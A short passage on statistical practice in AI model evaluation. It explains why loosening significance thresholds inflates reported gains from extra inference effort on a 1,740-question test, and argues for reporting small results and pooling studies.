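Relaxing the threshold is a poor solution, however. In the experiment with 1,740 questions, an observed gain has to be at least 2.1 points to be significant, so if the true gain is one point, every significant positive result will be more than double the true gain. A looser threshold would detect more real gains, but it would also accept more settings that have no effect.

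The gates are better applied to what the experimenter claims than to what gets published. A study that finds a gain of one point, with an interval from −1 to +3, should report that result and release the answers to each question so that other researchers can combine them with their own. Pooling five such studies of the same model, each with 1,740 independent questions, would narrow the interval to about one point either side of the estimate. In the meantime, someone choosing an effort setting can act on the estimate if the extra tokens are cheap and harm is unlikely. The claim that extra computation improves a model's judgment can wait for the larger sample, because people will apply it to untested questions.
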